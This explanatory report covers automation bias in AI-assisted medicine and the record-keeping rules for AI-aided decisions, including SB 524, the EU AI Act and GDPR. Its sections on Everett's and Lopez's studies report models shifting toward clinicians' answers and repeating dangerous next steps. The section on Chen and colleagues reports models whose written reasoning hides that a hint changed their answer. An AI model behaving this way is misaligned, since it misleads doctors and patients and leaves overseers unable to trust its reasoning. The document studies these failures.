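*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of validation in medicine. In it, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the pathologist overestimates it, the test can give a false negative.

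Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detection program that was accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest. It was not given the experts' estimates, so any agreement was coincidence rather than sycophancy.

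The researchers treated each final estimate as a blend of two earlier ones:

final estimate ≈ a × expert's first estimate + b × AI's estimate

They worked out the weights a and b for two sets of cases. In both sets, the expert was more than five percentage points off before and after seeing the AI's figure.

| | AI within 15 points of the expert and wrong in the same direction | AI more than 15 points from the expert |
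|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI more weight when its error matched their own, and they were more confident in the result. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

The difference in weights matters little in practice. If the AI's estimate is 10 points from the expert's, a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.43 changes the final estimate by less than 2 points. The difference is also hard to measure, because when the expert's first estimate is close to the AI's, it is hard to determine statistically which one the expert followed. On a simpler scale, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, the experts averaged 0.55 when the AI's estimate was close to their own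 and 0.49 when it was not.

The difference in confidence is larger and more worrying, since all these estimates were wrong. But it is between different images, and the AI and the expert may have agreed more often on images that looked easy. The researchers also selected these cases because the final estimate was wrong. An independent program's agreement is evidence that an estimate is right, so an expert who feels surer after seeing it may be reasoning well and still be wrong some of the time. A test of whether agreement made the experts overconfident would also have to count the cases in which they and the AI agreed and were right.

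The researchers expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias but concluded that it weakened it. The distance between the expert's final estimate and the AI's was about 0.65 of the original distance without the countdown, and 0.56 with it. A simpler explanation is that hurried experts may have relied more on the AI in general. Experts would produce these same figures if they always moved 35% of the way towards the AI without the countdown and 44% with it, however close its estimate was to theirs. The researchers themselves suggest that automation bias took over.

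The AI did make the experts more accurate on average. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the experiment, reports that the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The result was less favourable when measured only by whether experts put an image on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. Wrong AI estimates overturned 38 correct judgements, while right ones corrected 29 mistakes. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because the experts never judged the images a second time without the AI.

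The 38 reversals are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates. Reversals can happen only when the expert was right and the AI wrong, so the rate among those cases would be higher. Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

### Advice with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could still mislead doctors who had been taught about its faults. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other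 half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, at about 28 points each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

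The AI's errors still affected physicians who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether an assistant that gives three good recommendations and three bad ones is better or worse than none. Because the trial compared final scores, it cannot separate physicians whom the AI misled from those whose own mistakes it confirmed. Most of the loss probably came from misleading advice, since a planted error would only sometimes match a mistake that a physician was about to make anyway.

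An earlier experiment on mammograms, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they overstate how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

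In 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, included 72 physicians with AI training, and three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal and a score showing how far to trust each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

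The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models. It may have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors and the other models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, research on correlated errors suggests that the other models may make it too, and the light could then show green. Because the errors were planted, the trial also does not show how often the newer model would mislead a doctor by itself.

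### Misled or confirmed in error

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to count both kinds of failure. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, an AI assistant that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

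The published counts imply the following results for the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

Wrong advice misled physicians in 17 decisions. In another 44, the physician and CORA were both wrong, and none of the final answers was right. Research on automation bias often counts only overturned answers, a method that would miss all 44.

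CORA should not be blamed for all of them, though. Some of the 44 physicians may have chosen a different wrong answer from CORA's, in which case it did not confirm theirs. Most would probably have stayed wrong without any AI, since they had just answered the question and had learned nothing new. The same caution applies to Rosenbacke's earlier study of ear infections, which Rosbach and colleagues describe. Almost no doctor in that study revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. In both studies, the AI's agreement failed to correct the doctor, but nobody measured how many doctors would have corrected themselves without it.

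The largest group of final errors, 61 of 128, came from physicians who did not accept CORA's correct answer. Making physicians more sceptical of the AI might have prevented some of the 17 decisions in which it misled them, but it might also have led them to reject more correct answers.

Citations made physicians more willing to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the correct answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. The physicians rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had persuaded them.

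### AI as first or second opinion

All of Chanda's participants answered before they saw the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether this order matters. They randomly assigned 70 doctors in the United States to use a specially instructed version of GPT-4 as either a first or a second opinion on up to six written cases. Doctors in the first-opinion group read the AI's analysis before writing their own. Those in the second-opinion group wrote their answers using ordinary medical resources, gave the AI both the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers.

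In the journal version of the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than the doctors who used it. The 3-point difference between the first-opinion and second-opinion groups could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The first-opinion group did score about 9 points higher than the second-opinion group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test closest to an actual decision.

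The second-opinion group's scores on that part rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 75% for doctors without AI is this group's average before they saw the AI's answer, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice. But physicians given ordinary GPT-4 in an earlier trial with the same cases did not improve significantly, which suggests that the way this system presented its advice helped.

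*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found substantial gains both when doctors diagnosed before using the AI and when they used it throughout. But junior specialists worked one way and residents the other, so the study cannot isolate the effect of diagnosing first.

### How the doctor's answer changed the AI's

Everett's team had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. While reading the transcripts, they suspected that it was not doing so. They compared 29 cases in which the AI had received a doctor's answers with 29 in which it had not, checking how often its supposedly independent analysis contained everything the doctor had proposed.

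| | AI had not seen the doctor's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list | 3% | 48% |
| All the doctor's next steps appeared in the AI's list | 24% | 52% |

The AI's answer moved towards what the doctor had already entered. Its list had room for five diagnoses, so if it included all three of the doctor's, only two could be new. In the second-opinion group, 97% of doctors said that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list. Some of that confidence came from reading their own diagnoses again.

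This analysis covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. It also does not show that the AI's answers got worse, because a doctor's diagnoses may be good. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's diagnoses affect newer models' answers. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for 21 versions. Each version analysed a case alone, then with the notes of a simulated expert whose list of diagnoses included the correct one, and with those of a simulated clinician whose list left it out.

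The expert's notes made every version more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain is repetition, since the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting showed no drop. The problem that Everett's team found is therefore much smaller in some newer models, though more reasoning did not help consistently in every model family.

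The misleading notes also proposed next steps that an inexperienced clinician might recommend, and expert raters judged how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to a patient's death. GPT-5 at its highest setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. The average across all versions was 32%, which fell to 5% when the researchers kept only steps that a model had repeated in more than half of 20 runs. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models tested. This result matches the experiments on wording, in which models agreed more with users who sounded convinced.

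### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The usual safeguard against automation bias is to have doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This lets an investigator see later what the doctor thought without help, but it does not guarantee that the doctor will keep a correct answer. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

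The safeguard can also make the AI less independent if the doctor's answer goes into the prompt, because the AI's second opinion may then partly copy the doctor's. An instruction to ignore the doctor's view did not prevent this in Everett's trial. It is safer for the software to send the AI the case alone, in a separate request, and show it the doctor's reasoning only after it has answered. The AI can then compare the two answers and still give the doctor a critique.

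Even then, the doctor and the AI may make the same mistake independently, as the pathologists and their AI did.

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or images. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real consultations, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but a test of overall patterns could miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a serious error.

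### Detection rates after AI was introduced

Asking doctors to decide first also assumes that they will remain good at judging without AI. An August 2025 study of colonoscopy raised doubts about this. After several hospitals introduced software that highlights possible growths during the examination, the researchers measured how well doctors did without it. They used the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

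In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI on 1,443 patients at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The plausible range for this drop is about 2 to 10 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

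The main objection is that the study was observational. It compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. Anything else that changed at the centres between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. A group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection rates were falling anyway. Each period was only three months long, so the study also cannot show whether the decline lasts.

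Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could have become less attentive because they were used to having software monitor the screen with them, and attention might recover faster than skill. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result surprising and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

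However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors learn from detection software over time. This is plausible, because in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people's own estimates improved after they worked with an accurate system. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for a year or more and regularly measuring how many adenomas each group finds without it.

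## Rules on recording AI's part in a decision

Chanda and colleagues recorded each doctor's answer before and after showing the AI's, so they could tell which doctors the AI had misled and which had already made the mistake it repeated. Workplaces seldom keep comparable records. To reconstruct how an assistant came to endorse a decision, an investigator would need the prompt and any material supplied with it, the model version, the output, any changes the user made before passing it on, and the user's own reason for accepting it.

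The prompt matters most when the AI endorsed the user's decision, because it often shows whether she had already made up her mind. Without a record of the material supplied to the model, nobody can tell whether it missed a contract or was never given it. The model version matters because a model's behaviour can change within days, as GPT-4o's did when OpenAI updated it in April 2025. Software can log the prompt, the material and the version, but the user has to supply her reason for the decision.

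The records of all three decisions from 2025 had gaps. Krafton's chief executive deleted his conversations, a chief inspector in Birmingham threw away his notes of the meeting with the Dutch police, and the US government did not mention ChatGPT in its first record of the humanities grants.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns the audio from a police officer's body camera into a written report, with bracketed gaps for details the officer should add. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement of having reviewed it, and can then paste it into the department's own system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes police use of such software, examined departments' records and Axon's manuals in 2025 and found that Draft One did not save the AI's draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window.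 An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

The logs that departments could export showed little more than an officer's request for a draft and signed acknowledgement. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 AI-drafted reports from a period of about four months, but only because each one carried a searchable disclosure. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. Axon did track which reports used the product, and it exported the data for a Colorado department struggling to answer a journalist's request.

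Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports Axon's reply that Draft One mirrors the way police have long written reports, in which only the approved version survives and the officer is responsible for all of it. But holding the officer responsible doesn't show how a mistake got in. Unlike a report written in a word processor, a Draft One report can contain text from both the officer and the software. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening. If the report turns this into a confession, the recording may expose the error, but it won't show whether the officer or the software made it.

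California has since required more. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025 and that the law requires a disclosure on every page of an AI-drafted report. According to California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for state senators, the report must also identify the type of AI program and carry the officer's signature. According to the bill's digest, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 524*, an agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.

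| What an investigator needs | Draft One in mid-2025 | SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Not in the logs departments could export | No stated requirement |
| Material supplied | Body-camera audio, which police hold separately | The agency must identify the footage used |
| Model version | Not in those logs | Type of program only |
| Output | Not saved | First draft |
| What the officer changed | No record | Visible by comparing the first draft with the report |
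| Officer's reason for accepting the text | Signed acknowledgement | Signature |

The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* describes the law as requiring agencies to keep every draft and log who made each edit. But the bill's digest mentions only the first draft, and the legislature's analysis notes that late amendments narrowed the audit trail, so the law probably requires agencies to keep only the first draft. If an officer generated three drafts and used the third, comparing the saved first draft with the final report could then make the software's changes look like the officer's.

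A law like this might also have missed the invented football match in Birmingham. Copilot's answer entered the police force's files through a search, and a commander later wrote the report himself. His first draft would have contained the false match but nothing to show that it came from an AI.

### Chatbots and clinical notes at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots and lets them use these with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, first warned of a risk to patients in January 2026, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

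Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal application. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Yet the department had no way to identify which patient records an AI had helped write. Its safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year, had no category for AI. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

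That result is not evidence that the chatbots are safe. The official responsible for AI at the department's patient safety centre explained that a manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without identifying the chatbot's role. The inspectors do not describe any patient harmed by a chatbot, but they were very unlikely to find one using these records.

They do cite a study of AI-written notes that counted errors directly. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were equally serious. Serious hallucinations and serious omissions were therefore about equally common, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7%. Omissions are harder to discover later because the finished note contains nothing to check.

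The department was stricter with another product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use, monitoring and extra human oversight. It did not put the chatbots in that category, although most of the prompts staff shared were for the same kind of work. The department's AI leaders compared the chatbots to a search engine, much as Krafton's chief executive did at his trial. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot produces new text that can go into a patient's record.

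White House policy gave the leaders' approach some support. It directed agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and one leader described the guidance as "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the policy also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. The health service's head accepted the three recommendations, one only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for completing them. The patient safety centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. This will help only if the people filing reports can tell that a chatbot was involved, so the notes need a label too.

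### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

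For systems on the market before December 2027, such as an employer's screening software, the duties will apply only once the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. The company that supplies the system keeps the logs it controls, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A hiring system's log must help people trace risks and monitor the system, but the article does not specifically require it to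 include a recruiter's prompt or her reason for following a ranking.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The supplier in the invented example failed after eight months, and Derek Mobley's complaint about Workday covered job applications from up to three years earlier. Other laws can require organisations to keep logs for longer, and a careful employer would keep them at least until the deadline for a discrimination claim had passed.

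Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. The text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website requires suppliers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough when system design and working conditions also cause the bias. Flawed advice still influenced trained doctors and people with a low opinion of a hiring AI, which supports this doubt.

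Article 14 is also written for cases where the AI suggests a decision first, so its warning would probably do little to help a recruiter who already has a favourite candidate and asks an assistant for reasons to hire him.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output and that seriously affect the person. The amending law did not postpone Article 86, which formally began to apply in August 2026, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before December 2027. An employer could also claim that it had decided first and that the AI merely agreed.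 Without a record of the order of events, the applicant could not easily disprove this.

### When a score counts as the decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Companies could seemingly avoid this rule by having a person make the final choice. The EU Court of Justice limited this workaround on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

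A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Workday makes a similar argument in the American lawsuit against it, saying that it is a vendor and made no decisions.

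The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had reported that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would owe the woman an explanation. The bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

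The ruling makes human involvement a question of fact. An organisation could try to show that its staff used their own judgement by counting how often their final choices differed from the recommendations. Judge McMahon applied a similar test to Fox's use of ChatGPT's answers. The Court did not say how much reliance is "strong", though. It also dealt with a score that arrives before the decision, so its reasoning fits automation bias better than validation. If a bank manager decided to refuse a loan and then asked an assistant to confirm the refusal, the assistant's reply would not obviously be the decision.

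The GDPR right may prove more useful than the newer right in Article 86, partly because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, according to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society.

### Everyday uses outside these rules

Whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intended, as stated in the instructions and marketing. A general-purpose assistant that helps an analyst judge a packaging supplier is not intended for any purpose the Act lists as high-risk. The high-risk rules would not cover Krafton's dispute over the earnout either, even if the company were based in Europe, and they most likely would not cover a question about a football club's last visit. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not cover a company's choice of supplier, because it applies only to decisions about individuals.

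The boundary is less clear when someone uses an ordinary chatbot for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. If one recruiter pasted résumés into the chatbot, perhaps without anyone else knowing, the employer could become legally responsible for a system it did not build.

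The Act's main requirement for chatbots in general is transparency. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, places chatbots among the systems that could deceive people about what they are dealing with. The analyst knew she was using an AI, but her board did not, and these duties are not aimed at people in the board's position.

One duty does cover everyday use. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI understood it well enough. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that, under the amending law, organisations now only have to support the development of this knowledge and need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

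### Whether conversations with an AI are privileged

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In two February 2026 rulings, courts applied these rules to AI chats and reached different results.

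In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents that a fraud defendant had produced with Claude. Claude was not a lawyer, and under its maker's privacy policy the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff indicated that he might have ruled differently if they had.

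In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about the use of ChatGPT in preparing the case. Disclosing the material to an opponent would have ended its protection, but the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so using it did not count as such a disclosure. The rulings differ mainly on whether a litigant's own preparation must be directed by a lawyer to be protected. Neither ruling binds other courts.

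The analyst could not have relied on either doctrine, because she was neither seeking legal advice nor preparing for a lawsuit. If the company later sued over the contract, its opponent could probably obtain her conversation. Companies therefore have a reason to keep as few of these records as possible, but once a company can foresee a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to do so.

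### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Even a complete log may not show why a model gave its answer. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and an investigator might hope this reasoning would show whether the user's opinion had swayed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

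When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In most cases, then, nobody could have learned about the hint's effect from the reasoning. One of the hints, a professor's remark, resembles a user stating her own view. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current assistants may be quite different.

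A better method is for the investigator to rerun the question several times without the user's opinion and see whether the verdict changes. A change is evidence of sycophancy that does not depend on the model's explanation of its answer. This test requires the exact prompt, the supplied material and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have since withdrawn.

### The person who signs

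SB 524 requires an officer's signature, the AI Act requires a human overseer, and the leaders at Veterans Affairs stressed each user's responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of such arrangements in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame even when that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

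Michael McDonald, whose name appeared on the humanities agency's cancellation notices, was in a similar position. Emails and testimony showed the judge who had overruled him. He would have looked responsible if the judge had seen only the signed notices.

The idea can also excuse too much. An officer using Draft One was present at the scene, can change every word and can check the draft against the recording. If he signs without reading, he has neglected his job and is not a victim of the software. A signature is meaningful only if the signer had the time, information and authority to refuse. A department could easily record some of this, for example by logging how long the draft was open and how much of it the officer changed. An officer who changes little in one long draft may have read it and found it good, but the same pattern across hundreds of reports would justify a closer look.

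### The case against recording everything

Chatbot conversations cost little to store but take a long time to read. Nearly 11,000 people were active over 90 days on one of the Veterans Affairs sites for discussing its chatbot. If each of them held five conversations every working day, the department would accumulate more than 13 million a year. Nobody could review them all, so an organisation that keeps them may still miss a warning that a court later finds in them.

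The logs would also contain patients' histories, complaints about colleagues and half-formed ideas. Each copy could leak, and European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. People who know that a manager may read their prompts could also leave out their doubts. The analyst might be less willing to type that she had never opened the supplier's accounts, although the assistant would need to know that to give her good advice.

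Staff can also avoid the log by using a private account. Someone at West Midlands Police used Copilot without authorisation, so a rule covering only approved software would have produced no record of it. Strict logging could make unlogged use more common, and the organisation would then have little information about the uses that most need checking.

These objections apply more strongly to logging every conversation than to recording only those that support an important decision. Standard prompts would reduce the work further. The inspectors at Veterans Affairs used Copilot Chat for their own review, with prompts that colleagues had examined and tested, and disclosed this in their report. An organisation that does the same can record one approved prompt instead of thousands of improvised ones, and word it as a neutral question.

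For an important decision, the organisation could then ask the user to write down her own view before consulting the assistant and, afterwards, why she accepted its answer. The analyst would have had to write "probably low, accounts not checked" before she asked the assistant for reasons, and her manager could have read that line in a few seconds.
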